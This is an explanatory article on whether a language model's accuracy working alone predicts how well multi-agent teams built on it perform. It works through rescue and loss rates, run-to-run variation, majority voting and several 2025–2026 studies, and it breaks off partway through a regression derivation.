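# Does a language model's solo correctness predict the success of a multi-agent system built on it?

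## Solo correctness, agent teams and what it means for one to predict the other

A large language model is a program that continues text, so it answers a question by writing a fragment at a time. Many AI systems now run several copies of one model together. The copies divide up a task, criticise each other's drafts, or answer separately and vote, and the system returns a single result. Researchers call this a multi-agent system, or a team, and the model behind every member is the base model. A team costs more to run than one copy, so anyone building one would like to know beforehand whether it will be worth the extra cost. The obvious guide is how well the base model does alone. Solo correctness is whether the model, working alone, gets a given question right or completes a given task. The solo baseline is the share of a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) that a single agent completes.

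"Does solo correctness predict the team's success?" contains at least three questions, and the answer to each depends on what counts as solo and what the prediction is compared with.

### One agent and its loop

At its simplest, the base model reads a question and answers in one pass. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as working in a loop. The history starts with only the task. The model reads the history and picks an action, such as a web search or a piece of code to run. The environment returns a result, and the program adds the action and the result to the history. The loop repeats until the agent finishes or reaches its limit.

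PlanCraft, one of Kim and colleagues' test sets, uses the crafting rules of the video game Minecraft. An efficient single agent can make a diorite wall in three turns. It looks up the recipe (six blocks of diorite, two by three), moves the diorite into the crafting grid, and crafts the wall. Kim and colleagues count this as a single agent because one model instance makes every decision in one continuous loop. They would still count it as one however many tools it called, and even if it stopped to criticise its own plan.

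"Solo" can mean a single pass or a longer process in which the model revises its own work, and studies use both. In *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, Zhao, Chen and Su (2026) report the accuracy of one base-model pass separately from that of a "single-agent system", which runs for two rounds and reads its own first answer before writing the second. In Kim and colleagues' work, the solo score always comes from the longer process.

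The choice of comparison can decide whether a team seems to help. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) put 4,900 multiple-choice questions to copies of GPT-4o. A single call got 75.13% right. Five copies that read each other's reasoning wherever they disagreed, and then voted, got 77.35%. Five copies that only voted got 76.22%, and five that reconsidered their disputed answers without seeing anyone else's, then voted, also got 77.35%. Debate therefore gained 2.2 points over a single call but nothing over reconsidering independently and voting.

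Some comparisons between a single agent and a team also change the model. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) compared a three-agent panel with a single agent running a smaller model, and the panel scored 8.5 points higher on one fact-checking dataset. Against a single agent running a stronger reasoning model, the panel scored 1.3 points lower. Ji points out that neither difference isolates the effect of debate, because the single agent and the panel ran different models.

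### Five ways to arrange a team

An architecture fixes who passes messages to whom. Five recur in the literature, and the diorite wall is enough to show how they differ.

In an independent team, several agents work on the same task without seeing each other's work, and a final step combines their outputs. Kim and colleagues only join the outputs together, without voting or checking, whereas other researchers take the majority answer. These are different systems, so results for "independent agents" under one rule are not results about the other.

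In a sequential team, agents work one after another. In Zhao and colleagues' version, a planner writes the steps (find the recipe, place the blocks, craft), a solver carries them out, a critic looks for mistakes and a fourth agent gives the final answer. A round is one pass in which every agent produces output. Each agent sees only what the agent before it wrote, except that from the second round on the planner sees everything from earlier rounds.

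A centralised team has an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others and combines their results. Kim and colleagues describe how such a team split up the crafting job. One agent researched the recipe, which a single lookup would have supplied, and another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. A third did the crafting, which was the only necessary step.

A debate, also called a decentralised team, has no orchestrator. Each agent proposes a way to build the wall, reads the others' proposals and may change its own. After the last round, the team takes a majority vote or settles on a consensus. A hybrid team keeps the orchestrator but also lets the workers read each other's messages, so the agent placing the blocks would have both the orchestrator's instructions and the other workers' notes on the recipe.

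These arrangements use different amounts of computation. Over two rounds, Zhao and colleagues' self-revising single agent calls the model twice, their debate six times, and their sequential, centralised and hybrid teams eight times each. Kim and colleagues measure coordination overhead as the extra turns a team takes, as a percentage of the turns a single agent takes. If a single agent needed three turns for the wall and a team took twelve, the overhead would be 300%. Overhead averaged 58% for independent teams, 263% for debate, 285% for centralised teams and 515% for hybrid teams. A fair test therefore needs to allow the single agent as much computation as the team.

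### Three claims under one word

For a fixed model, solo correctness may predict team success across questions, meaning that a team of the model's copies usually gets right the questions the model gets right alone. Zhao and colleagues examine this claim by training a classifier to predict whether a system's answer is correct. One of the classifier's many inputs is whether the base model answered the question correctly.

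A different claim is that models with higher solo scores make teams with higher scores. Testing this claim requires many models, and the result wouldn't show which questions a team will solve. Kim and colleagues' study, which used nine models from three companies, is suited to testing it.

Kim and colleagues also claim that the solo baseline predicts whether a team will beat the single agent at all. According to them, coordination stops helping once that baseline reaches about 45%.

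These claims are easy to confuse, but each can hold where another fails. Suppose every team scores the same as its model does alone, but the team's failures fall on questions at random. Solo scores then predict team scores perfectly, but the solo result on a particular question doesn't help predict the team's result on it. If the model scores 80% alone, its team has an 80% chance of answering the question correctly whether or not the model did. Or suppose every team scores 60%, whatever model it runs on. Solo scores then don't help predict team scores, but the models that gain from a team are exactly those that score below 60% alone. And if every team scored five points above its model, solo scores would predict team scores exactly but wouldn't help identify which models gain, because all of them would.

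### Rescues and losses

A little bookkeeping shows how the claims fit together. Let s be the solo accuracy. Let the rescue rate r be the share of the solo model's failures that the team gets right, and the loss rate l the share of its successes that the team gets wrong. The team's correct answers come from two places: solo successes that it keeps, and solo failures that it rescues. So

team accuracy = s(1 − l) + (1 − s)r.

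Subtracting s leaves the gain:

gain = (1 − s)r − sl.

The gain is positive when (1 − s)r exceeds sl, that is, when s < r/(r + l). This is an identity, so it holds for any team and any set of questions, however the agents interact.

Take a team that rescues 20% of failures and loses 10% of successes, and give it 100 questions.

| Solo score | Successes kept | Failures rescued | Team score | Gain | Questions on which solo and team results agree |
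|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | 12 | 48 | +8 | 84 |
| 67 | 60 | 7 | 67 | 0 | 87 |
| 80 | 72 | 4 | 76 | −4 | 88 |

With the same two rates, the team raises accuracy for a model that scores 40% alone and lowers it for one that scores 80%. The break-even point is 0.20/0.30, or 67%. In every row, the solo result matches the team's result on the same question at least 84% of the time (last column). Solo results can therefore predict team results well whether the team raises accuracy, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

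The table also shows that any team that corrects a fixed share of wrong answers and spoils a fixed share of right ones has a solo score above which it does harm. Such a threshold may appear in data only because strong models have few wrong answers left to correct and many right ones to spoil, so it does not show that they coordinate badly. There is also no reason to expect the two rates to stay fixed as models change. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026), a study of debate in mathematics, reports that stronger models change their answers less often. If that halved both rates, the break-even point would stay at 67%, since it depends only on their ratio. If it reduced the rate of spoiling by a larger proportion than the rate of correction, the break-even point would rise.

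A team's final accuracy can depend heavily on how many correct answers it spoils. *HCP-MAD* (2026) sorts answers on the knowledge test MMLU by whether they were right before and after a team procedure. Under ordinary debate, 66.81% stayed right, 14.85% went from right to wrong, 6.11% went from wrong to right and 12.23% stayed wrong. Accuracy therefore fell almost nine points, from 81.7% to 72.9%, with a rescue rate of 33% and a loss rate of 18%. The paper's own method, a debate among different models, started from nearly the same accuracy (81.1%) and rescued nearly the same share of failures (34%), but it spoiled only 1.4% of successes and finished at 86.3%. The starting scores were too similar to predict which procedure would help.

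Hao and colleagues found no net change in accuracy when five copies of a model read each other's reasoning instead of reconsidering privately. The switch made 107 questions right and 107 wrong, and the two procedures agreed on about 96% of questions. The results for Ji's panel varied by dataset. When the panel's answer differed from the single reference agent's, the panel's was the correct one 54.3% of the time on one dataset, 50.2% on another and 29.6% on a third.

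### The second solo run

A solo result is often partly luck, though it is treated above as a fact about the model. The same model may answer the same question differently a second time, so even without a team, a second solo run will "rescue" some of the first run's failures and "lose" some of its successes.

How often two runs of the same model agree depends on how its chance of success varies across questions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on half the questions and a 10% chance on the other half, for an average of 50%. Two separate runs will agree on 82% of questions, because both mostly succeed on the easy half and fail on the hard half. If the model had a 50% chance on every question, the average would be the same, but the runs would agree on only 50%. In the uneven case, the second run succeeds on 18% of the questions the first run failed and fails on 18% of those the first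 run got right.

Measurements show a similar pattern. Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ComponentBench*, had agents operate parts of web pages such as sliders and date pickers, and ran each agent twice on the same 278 tasks. GPT-5 mini, working from screenshots, scored 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome, 24 in each direction. In the terms used above, the second run had a rescue rate of 18% and a loss rate of 16%. Across eight combinations of model and interface, the two runs agreed on between 82.7% and 97.5% of tasks. If solo correctness predicted a team's result on 85% of tasks, that would therefore be within the range of agreement between two runs of a single agent.

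The control also has to come from the same model on the same tasks, because how much results vary from run to run differs too widely to subtract a standard allowance. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), another test of agents that operate computers, one agent earned full credit on 42 of 50 tasks in all five of its runs and on six tasks in none. For that agent, solo correctness is close to a fixed property of the task. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which tests small coding agents, 35 of 128 tasks had mixed results over eight runs. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a mid-range coding model five times and got mixed results on 16 of 32 test points.

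Repeating the solo run matters most when researchers test a team only on questions that the solo run failed. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated tasks that already had a recorded benchmark score. Where the repeats varied, recorded passes tended to score lower and recorded failures higher, and these changes cancelled out in the average. A team given only the failed questions will therefore get some right even if it is no better than the solo model.

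Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured the effect in teams. They collected 536 failed team runs on hard web tasks and gave each up to three more attempts. Starting again succeeded in 6.90% of cases, asking the team to reflect on its failed output first in 4.29%, and adding a critic agent in 3.73%. A researcher who tested only the critic might have reported that it repairs failures, without seeing that starting again worked more often. Successes also depended partly on chance. Of 54 runs that had succeeded, 39 failed at least once when the researchers repeated them three times, even with the model's sampling randomness set to zero.

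One way to test this is to run the model alone twice and the team once, then compare how well the first solo run predicts the team's results with how well it predicts the second solo run's. If it predicts both equally well, the prediction reflects how hard the questions are and nothing specific to teams. If it predicts the team less well, coordination is changing which questions get solved, for better or worse. If it predicts the team better, the team's result depends partly on that particular run, as expected when the solo answer is also an agent's opening answer in the debate. It is best to compare rescue and loss rates separately, because accurate systems have high raw agreement even when their errors are unrelated. For example, two runs that are each right 95% of the time would still agree on about 90% of questions.

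### What a vote does

The plainest team has three agents that answer independently and take the majority. If each is right with probability p, all three are right with probability p³, and exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), since any one of the three may be the odd one out. The majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

At p = 0.6 this comes to 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, and at p = 0.4 it is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352. Voting raises accuracy when p is above one half and lowers it when p is below, a result that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. The effect grows with more voters. For p above one half and an odd number n of independent samples, *Odds Law* (2026) gives a lower bound of 1 − exp(−2n(p − ½)²) on the probability that the majority is right. With 101 samples at p = 0.6, the bound is about 87%.

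The threshold of one half applies to questions with two possible answers. With more, the right answer only has to be the most common one. If a model picks the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, the vote will reliably find the right answer if enough copies vote independently. Independence matters more than the threshold, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the vote less accurate than the formula predicts.

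Even if votes are independent, p is the chance of success on one question, whereas a benchmark score is an average over many. Majority voting can therefore lower a score that is above one half. For example, a model might always get half of a set of two-answer questions right and have a 30% chance on each of the rest, for a solo score of 65%. With a majority of three votes, accuracy stays at 100% on the easy half but falls from 30% to 21.6% on the hard half, so the team scores 60.8%. A team's average success rate can also differ from the reliability of a particular vote. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) calculates that 14 independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, reach a correct majority 93.8% of the time, but that a majority of eight to six is right only 84.5% of the time.

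Voting also shows why the source of the solo answer matters. Suppose three voters each have a 60% chance of being right on every question, which makes the team right 64.8% of the time. If the solo answer comes from one of these voters, the team is right 84% of the time when that voter is right and 36% of the time when it is wrong, and solo and team agree on 76% of questions. If the solo answer comes from a separate fourth run, the team is right 64.8% of the time whether or not that run is right, and agreement falls to 53%, compared with 52% between two solo runs.

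## The view that solo correctness largely settles the team's result

According to the first of the four views, a team made of copies of one model mostly reproduces what that model can already do, so the solo result on a question is the best guide to the team's result. The copies share the same gaps in ability, so a model that can't do a piece of algebra as the solver can't do it as the critic either. A theoretical paper, *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, supports this view for teams of identical agents. It argues that the uncertainty of the task limits performance, whatever the number of agents, and it finds strongly diminishing returns from adding copies. Mixing different models, prompts or tools kept producing gains, so the argument doesn't extend to mixed teams.

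*On the Uncertainty of Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026), also titled *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, gives the most detailed evidence on individual questions. One of its examples illustrates the mechanism with a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The problem asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 equals 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. Because b is above 9, b + 7 must be 28 or 56, so b is 21 or 49, and the sum is 70.

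In a sequential team of Qwen3-4B copies, the planner had instructions not to calculate, but it solved the whole problem in its private reasoning, and each later agent, including the critic, checked the answer. In a team of LLaMA-3.2-3B copies, the planner made an algebra mistake and arrived at b = 7, which the question rules out. The solver followed the plan. The critic, which was no better at algebra than the planner, called the solution mostly correct, then made a new mistake that led to 204, which the final agent returned.

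### The experiment

Zhao and colleagues used five small open models: Meta's LLaMA with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. They needed open models because the study required the probability of every possible word, and commercial services usually return only the text or the probabilities of the few most likely words.

The questions came from six benchmarks. Four cover mathematics: the first 100 problems of GSM8K (school arithmetic), 500 competition problems from MATH500, and 30 problems each from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The other two are HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks, and MMLU, from which the researchers took the first 1,000 questions. Each model answered the questions in a single pass, as a single agent that revised its own work, and in four kinds of team: sequential, centralised, debate and hybrid. The agents worked for two rounds. HumanEval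 had no debate team because majority voting works badly on programs.

The analysis covers 44,780 runs. Five models answering 1,824 questions give 9,120 runs per architecture. Five architectures would give 45,600, and leaving out debate on HumanEval removes 820. The total therefore includes the single agent as one of the five architectures, and a fifth of the results that the researchers call multi-agent come from it. MMLU supplies more than half of the questions.

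### Predicting whether a run is right

The main measurement is token entropy. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a model assigns a probability p to every token it could write next. The entropy at that point is −Σ p log p over these tokens. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.69 if two tokens have a 50% chance each, and 0.06 if one has a 99% chance and the other 1%.

Zhao and colleagues recorded the entropy at every token and summarised it for each run in many ways, such as each agent's average and peak, the spread between agents, and the change from one round to the next. These summaries, together with token counts, running times and a few other quantities, made up 245 features per run.

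They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict from these features whether the run's final answer was right. It combines two standard methods, XGBoost and LightGBM. Each builds a series of decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions about the features, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The classifier averages the probabilities from the two methods. To test it, the researchers split the runs into five parts with the same share of right answers, trained on four parts, predicted the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. They did so for each model family with three sets of features, and Zhao and colleagues report these accuracies:

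| Features the classifier receives | Number of features | LLaMA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the run itself | 224 | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| Plus the base model's entropy | 241 | 74.5% | 80.7% |
| Plus the base model's correctness | 245 | 81.2% | 91.6% |

This is the strongest result for the view. The classifier in the second row already uses detailed data on every agent's uncertainty. Adding four features about the base model's own answer, including whether it was right and whether it followed the required format, cuts the classifier's errors by more than half for Qwen (from 19.3% to 8.4%) and by about a quarter for LLaMA (from 25.5% to 18.8%).

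### How good is 91.6%?

If 85% of runs were right, a program that always predicted "right" would be 85% accurate. Zhao and colleagues don't state the share of right runs, but it can be estimated from two of their other figures. They report 86.77% accuracy and an F1 score of 88.92% for a similar classifier on all 44,780 runs. F1 is 2T/(2T + E), where T is the share of runs correctly predicted to be right and E is the share of wrong predictions. An accuracy of 86.77% makes E 13.23%, so T must be 53.1%. Any other right runs are among the wrong predictions, so between 53% and 66% of all runs were right. Every figure in the table is above that range, though the share may differ between LLaMA and Qwen.

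The same calculation is less favourable for Qwen3-14B, a larger model tested on four of the benchmarks. Between 80% and 86% of runs were right, so the 83.2% that the classifier reached from the features of the run itself may be no better than always predicting success. With the base model's correctness, it reached 93.2%, which is better than always predicting success.

Part of the predictions' accuracy comes from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones, because average success rates ranged from about 82% on GSM8K to 25% on AIME 2025. Within one benchmark, the features of the run add less. On GSM8K, predictions based on them were 87.6% accurate, compared with 82% for always predicting success. On AIME 2025, they were 83.3% accurate, compared with 75% for always predicting failure.

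The train-test split could also raise the figures. One question appears in many runs, under different models and architectures, and these runs can fall in both the training and test sets. The base-model features are the same for every architecture that runs a given model on a given question, so the classifier could use them to identify a question from the training set. But this is unlikely to explain the jump in the last row, because the base model's entropy would identify a question just as well, and adding it raised accuracy by less than two points.

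A harder problem is that the study has no second solo run to compare the 91.6% with. The single agent also answered every question, so its results could serve as a near substitute. Zhao and colleagues could compare how well the base model's result predicts the single agent's with how well it predicts each team's, but they report only pooled figures.

A separate experiment in the study allows a rough estimate of how often two runs of the same system agree. It ran each architecture three times with four of the five models, on up to 50 questions per benchmark. Two runs disagree when exactly one of them is right, and the share of questions on which this happens is twice the difference between the share that at least one of them gets right and their average accuracy. On MMLU, at least one run is right on 63.6% of questions and average accuracy is 59.0%, so two runs disagree on about 9% of questions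 and agree on 91%. Agreement ranges from 90% on GSM8K to 98% on AIME 2025, and averages about 92% when benchmarks are weighted by their number of questions in the main study.

Rerunning the same system would thus predict its result about as well as the classifier does for Qwen. The 92% figure combines the two families, but if it holds for Qwen alone, there is little left for coordination to explain in the Qwen teams' results. For LLaMA the gap is ten points, so either its runs vary more or something other than solo ability decides more of its results.

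### What the 0.96 measures

Zhao and colleagues report a "SHAP correlation" of about 0.96 for the base model's correctness. This figure is not the correlation between solo correctness and team correctness.

SHAP divides a prediction among the features used to make it. Suppose a classifier predicts a 60% chance of success on average and 90% for one run. SHAP gives each feature a share of the 30-point difference. It calculates the shares by adding the features in different orders and averaging how much each one changes the prediction. The idea comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley used it to divide a joint payoff among players.

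The reported correlation is between a feature's value and its contribution to the prediction. For solo correctness, it is close to 1 if a right solo answer consistently raises the prediction and a wrong one consistently lowers it, regardless of by how much. A feature that moved every prediction up or down by one point would have a correlation of 1 but be almost useless. So 0.96 shows that the classifier uses solo correctness in a consistent direction.

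The correlation between solo and team correctness is probably lower. A classifier could learn the rule "the team is right whenever the base model is right", so that rule is unlikely to be much more accurate than the trained classifier. Solo and team results therefore probably agree on no more than about 92% of questions for Qwen and 81% for LLaMA. If the base model and the team were each right 60% of the time and agreed on 91.6% of questions, the correlation would be a little over 0.8.

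A second measure, importance, does reflect how much the classifier relies on a feature. Solo correctness scores 1.0, but this means only that it ranked first, because the researchers rescale the scores so that the top feature always gets 1.0. Its rank is more convincing because it doesn't depend on one method. Solo correctness came first in four of five ranking methods and third in the other.

However, when the researchers removed features one at a time, accuracy never fell by more than 1.63 points, and the largest loss came from removing the length of the base model's output. Removing the base model's correctness probably had little effect because other features in the set also describe the base model's success and can take its place. The jump in the last row of the table should therefore be attributed to the four added features together.

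### A single agent wins in 43.3% of cases

The study's most quoted result is that a single agent outperforms multi-agent systems in 43.3% of cases, or 13 of the 30 pairs of one model and one benchmark. In those 13 pairs, the single agent had the highest accuracy of the five architectures and scored 6.28% above the average team, mostly on mathematics and with the smaller models. Some team did best in the other 17 pairs, though the single agent still beat at least one team in 13 of them.

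If all five architectures were equally good, each would come first in about 20% of the pairs, or about six. The single agent came first in 13, more than twice as many.

On the other hand, counting a pair as a win for teams whenever any of four teams comes first makes teams look better than they are. Suppose all five systems had a 50% chance of answering each of 30 AIME questions correctly. The best of the four teams would average about 59%, nine points above the single agent's average, through luck alone. Someone who has to choose a team before seeing the results doesn't get this advantage.

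Averaged over all the paired runs, hybrid teams scored 0.4 points below the single agent, centralised teams 1.8 below, debate teams 2.0 below and sequential teams 5.8 below. Apart from the sequential teams, the choice of architecture changed average accuracy very little, as one would expect if the model's own ability determines most results.

Some of the single agent's wins in the tests with Qwen3-14B are narrow. On AIME 2025 it scored 76.7% and the best team 73.3%, a difference of one question. On AIME 2024 it scored 82.8%, which matches 24 out of 29 but no score out of the full 30 questions. The best team scored 80.0%, or 24 out of 30, so the single agent's lead may come from a missing run. The base model scored only 70.0% on AIME 2024 in a single pass, 10 points below the best team. A developer would therefore conclude that the team helped if the solo baseline were a single pass, but not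 if the model could revise its own work.

The pattern also failed to hold for one model, Qwen2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, with which the single agent never came first. Its developers trained this 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning (rewarding right answers) on 8,000 mathematics problems. That training may not be the cause, because Zhao and colleagues compare the model with their five other models and not with the same model before the training. The study tested no model above 14 billion parameters, so it can't show which pattern is typical of larger models. The researchers write that models of 27 to 70 billion parameters may behave differently.

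### Does the model's uncertainty cause the team to fail?

Zhao and colleagues argue that the base model's entropy not only predicts the team's success or failure but directly causes it, and that an uncertain model makes a worse team.

To support this, the researchers selected 28 features that didn't overlap too closely and applied two algorithms, PC and FCI, that infer causes from observed data. PC starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes a link if the two variables become independent when some of the others are held fixed. It then gives some of the remaining links a direction. For example, if A and B are unrelated overall but related among cases with the same value of C, then C is probably an effect of both. PC assumes that the data include every common cause, while FCI works similarly but allows for hidden ones. The researchers also fixed the order in time, so that the base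 model's entropy could affect the first round but not the reverse.

Both algorithms identified the base model's average entropy per token as a direct cause of correctness. Two methods that compare runs with similar values on other variables estimated the effect at −0.123 and −0.146. If they compared a high-entropy group with a low-entropy one, as such methods normally do, high entropy would lower the chance of a right answer by 12 to 15 percentage points.

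Question difficulty could also explain the link between uncertainty and failure. A hard question can make the model uncertain and the team fail, even if the uncertainty does no harm. The 28 variables include neither difficulty nor solo correctness. FCI can allow for a hidden cause, but only if its independence tests are reliable. The test in this study assumes roughly linear relationships and normally distributed variables, whereas the outcome is either right or wrong.

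The estimates passed three further checks, in which Zhao and colleagues added a random variable, replaced entropy with a meaningless variable, and repeated the calculation on 80% of the data. But a random variable is unrelated to everything, so adding it can't reveal the influence of difficulty. The researchers acknowledge that their causal claims rest on observation and call for experiments that change entropy directly, for instance through temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words.

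They had run a small experiment of this kind to check their other results. With Qwen3-4B on 100 MATH500 problems, they raised the temperature from 0.4 to 0.8, and average entropy roughly doubled. The teams' average accuracy was 73.7% at 0.4, 74.0% at 0.6 and 73.5% at 0.8. One hundred problems are too few to detect a small effect, but a fall of 12 points would probably have shown. The result fits the idea that entropy is a sign of difficulty better than the idea that it causes failure. However, temperature only changes how sharply a model chooses among options, and a model that is unsure because it lacks knowledge may behave differently.

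The comparison between model families supports the same conclusion. Within each family, runs with higher base-model entropy had lower accuracy. But the Qwen models were more accurate than the LLaMA models even though their total entropies were higher (100 to 1,000, versus mostly below 100), so a developer who chose a base model for its low total entropy would pick the less accurate family. Zhao and colleagues attribute this reversal to Qwen's habit of checking its work, which makes its answers longer and so increases their total entropy.

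### Without an answer key

Checking whether the base model was right requires the correct answer, so solo correctness can help a developer understand results on a test set, but it can't help decide whether to send a new question to a team. Of the 245 features, 224 describe the team's run, so they aren't available when that decision is made. Only the base model's entropy is available beforehand without an answer key, and it added less than two points.

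Entropy is also a poor stand-in for correctness when a model is confidently wrong. Zhao and colleagues counted the runs with below-median entropy and a wrong answer. These made up about 7.5% of runs for the two larger Qwen models, 25.6% for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 29.7% for the 3-billion-parameter one.

The classifier can choose among finished runs without an answer key, and Zhao and colleagues call it the Entropy Judger when it does this. A system answers the same question several times, the classifier estimates each run's chance of being right, and the answer from the run with the highest estimate is used. The researchers tested this in the experiment with three runs per question, averaging over four models and all architectures. Picking one of the three runs at random gives the accuracy of an ordinary run, and no method of choosing can exceed the share of questions with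 at least one right run.

| Benchmark | Random choice | Entropy Judger | At least one run right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.6% | 91.1% | 94.5% |
| MATH500 | 59.7% | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 31.1% | 32.5% | 35.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 23.3% |
| HumanEval | 30.2% | 31.9% | 33.9% |
| MMLU | 58.7% | 60.0% | 64.6% |

The average gain is 1.3 points, about a third of what a perfect choice would add, and it takes three times the computation of a single run. The last column is also relevant to the view itself, because three attempts by the same system solved only one to six points more than one attempt did. Most of the system's failures were therefore not bad luck that a second try would fix.

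Zhao and colleagues also report that the Judger far outperforms majority voting, which reached only 31.5% on GSM8K in their test. That figure can't be right for an ordinary vote, so the test doesn't show that the Judger is better than voting. If the three runs are right 88.6% of the time on average, and at least one is right on 94.5% of questions, then two or more must be right on at least 85% of questions. Perhaps the program that tallied the votes counted the same answer written in two ways as two different answers.

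The gains over random choice may also be overstated. The researchers trained the Judger on earlier runs and excluded the repeated runs, which in their view removed any risk of leakage. But the training data included earlier runs of the same models on the test questions, which were the first 50 from each benchmark. The Judger may do worse on questions that are new to it.

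## The view that a strong solo baseline leaves coordination little to add

Zhao and colleagues mainly asked whether a given run would succeed. A developer choosing between one agent and a team needs to know which will score higher. The second view holds that the solo baseline largely decides this. A team helps by correcting mistakes and covering ground that one agent would miss, but a strong model makes fewer mistakes and misses less. The work of coordinating doesn't shrink in the same way, because the agents still have to divide the job, read each other's messages and reconcile their results. Past some level of solo performance, the drawbacks of coordination outweigh its benefits.

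### Shrinking gains

In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) used a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to run three multi-agent systems whose developers had reported large gains with ChatGPT.

| Team system and benchmark | ChatGPT, alone and in a team | Gain | Gemini 2.0 Flash, alone and in a team | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, HumanEval (programming) | 67.0%, 87.7% | 20.7 | 90.2%, 93.2% | 3.0 |
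| Self-collaboration, MBPP (programming) | 52.2%, 68.2% | 16.0 | 79.6%, 80.8% | 1.2 |
| Debate, GSM8K (arithmetic) | 77%, 85% | 8 | 93.8%, 94.6% | 0.8 |

(Gao and colleagues print the first gain as 10.7 points, but the two scores differ by 20.7.)

Some of this shrinkage was inevitable, since a model that scores 90% alone can't gain 20 points. But the teams also removed a smaller share of the errors the model made alone. That share fell from 63% to 31% on HumanEval, from 33% to 6% on MBPP, and from 35% to 13% on GSM8K. Perhaps the questions a stronger model still gets wrong are ones its copies get wrong too.

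Gao and colleagues also compared results question by question. The team and the single agent were both right or both wrong on about 80% of questions. When the researchers moved from Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 2.0 Flash, both systems were right more often, but the numbers of rescues (only the team right) and losses (only the single agent right) hardly changed, so the team's gain can't have changed much either. The evidence for shrinking gains therefore comes mostly from the table, which takes its ChatGPT scores from other researchers' published results. No team in the table scored below its single agent, and teams were consistently ahead on the hard AIME problems. These results suggest that coordination adds less as models improve, but they don't suggest that it starts to do harm.

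### 260 configurations

Kim, Gu and colleagues make the stronger claim. Their December 2025 preprint appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

A configuration is one model in one architecture on one benchmark. The nine models are three each from OpenAI (GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5), Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5). Each ran as a single agent and in four types of team (independent, centralised, debate and hybrid), which gives 180 configurations across four benchmarks. Kim and colleagues later added two coding benchmarks, which supply the other 80 configurations. Only eight models ran on these because Anthropic had retired Sonnet 3.7.

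All six benchmarks require an agent to act, see what happens and adjust. They are PlanCraft (a crafting game), SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported bugs in real software), Terminal-Bench (completing tasks by typing commands), BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts spread over many web pages), Finance Agent (financial research) and Workbench (office work). Each configuration ran on 50 to 100 tasks per benchmark, except on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it ran on only 20.

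Every architecture used the same prompts and tools. Kim and colleagues write that they also matched the maximum total number of steps, giving the single agent more steps to make up for the team's parallel work. But in the settings they list, the single agent has at most 10 steps per task, whereas three debaters with three steps in each of three rounds have 27. If those settings applied throughout, the teams had more computation, which makes their gains less impressive and their losses more striking.

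| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team on average | Worst team on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | hybrid, 34.6% (−39%) | independent, 17.0% (−70%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | hybrid, 51.1% (−2%) | independent, 44.4% (−15%) |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | independent, 35.0% (+2%) | centralised, 27.8% (−19%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | debate, 34.7% (+9%) | independent, about 21% (−35%) |

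The percentages in brackets are relative to the single agent's score, so the 39% loss on PlanCraft is 22 points. The coding scores are averages over the nine models Kim and colleagues list for those benchmarks. Their description of the experiment includes only eight models and omits Gemini 3 Flash.

The diorite wall shows why teams did badly on PlanCraft. Each of the single agent's three turns depended on the one before, so a team had nothing useful to do in parallel. Splitting the job only added messages, which used up part of the budget for crafting. A single agent also keeps its whole history in view, whereas team members know only what others put into their messages. When each step depends on the last, one missing detail can make every later step fail.

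That explanation depends on the structure of the task, so it would apply to a weak model as well. PlanCraft's high solo baseline may therefore have little to do with the losses. On Workbench the single agent scored higher still, at 63%, yet debate teams gained 5.6%. On Terminal-Bench it scored only 34%, and three of the four kinds of team did worse on average. On Finance Agent, where the solo score was almost the same at 35%, teams gained 57% to 81%. Across benchmarks, the solo baseline does little to predict how much a team will gain or lose.

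### How the regression produces a threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula that predicts each configuration's score as a weighted sum of its properties. It has 19 predictors, including the solo baseline, the number of agents, the number of tools and an Intelligence Index, which combines the model's results on other benchmarks. They standardised the predictors, so that 0 means average and 1 means one standard deviation above average. The part that matters here is

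score = … + 0.250B + 0.040N − 0.236BN + …

where B is the solo baseline and N is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents.

The first weight means that, with an average number of agents, a baseline one standard deviation higher goes with a score 25 points higher. The product BN lets the effect of extra agents depend on the baseline. Collecting the terms that contain N gives

(0.040 − 0.236B)N.

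Adding agents raises the predicted score when the bracket is positive and lowers it when the bracket is negative. The bracket is zero at

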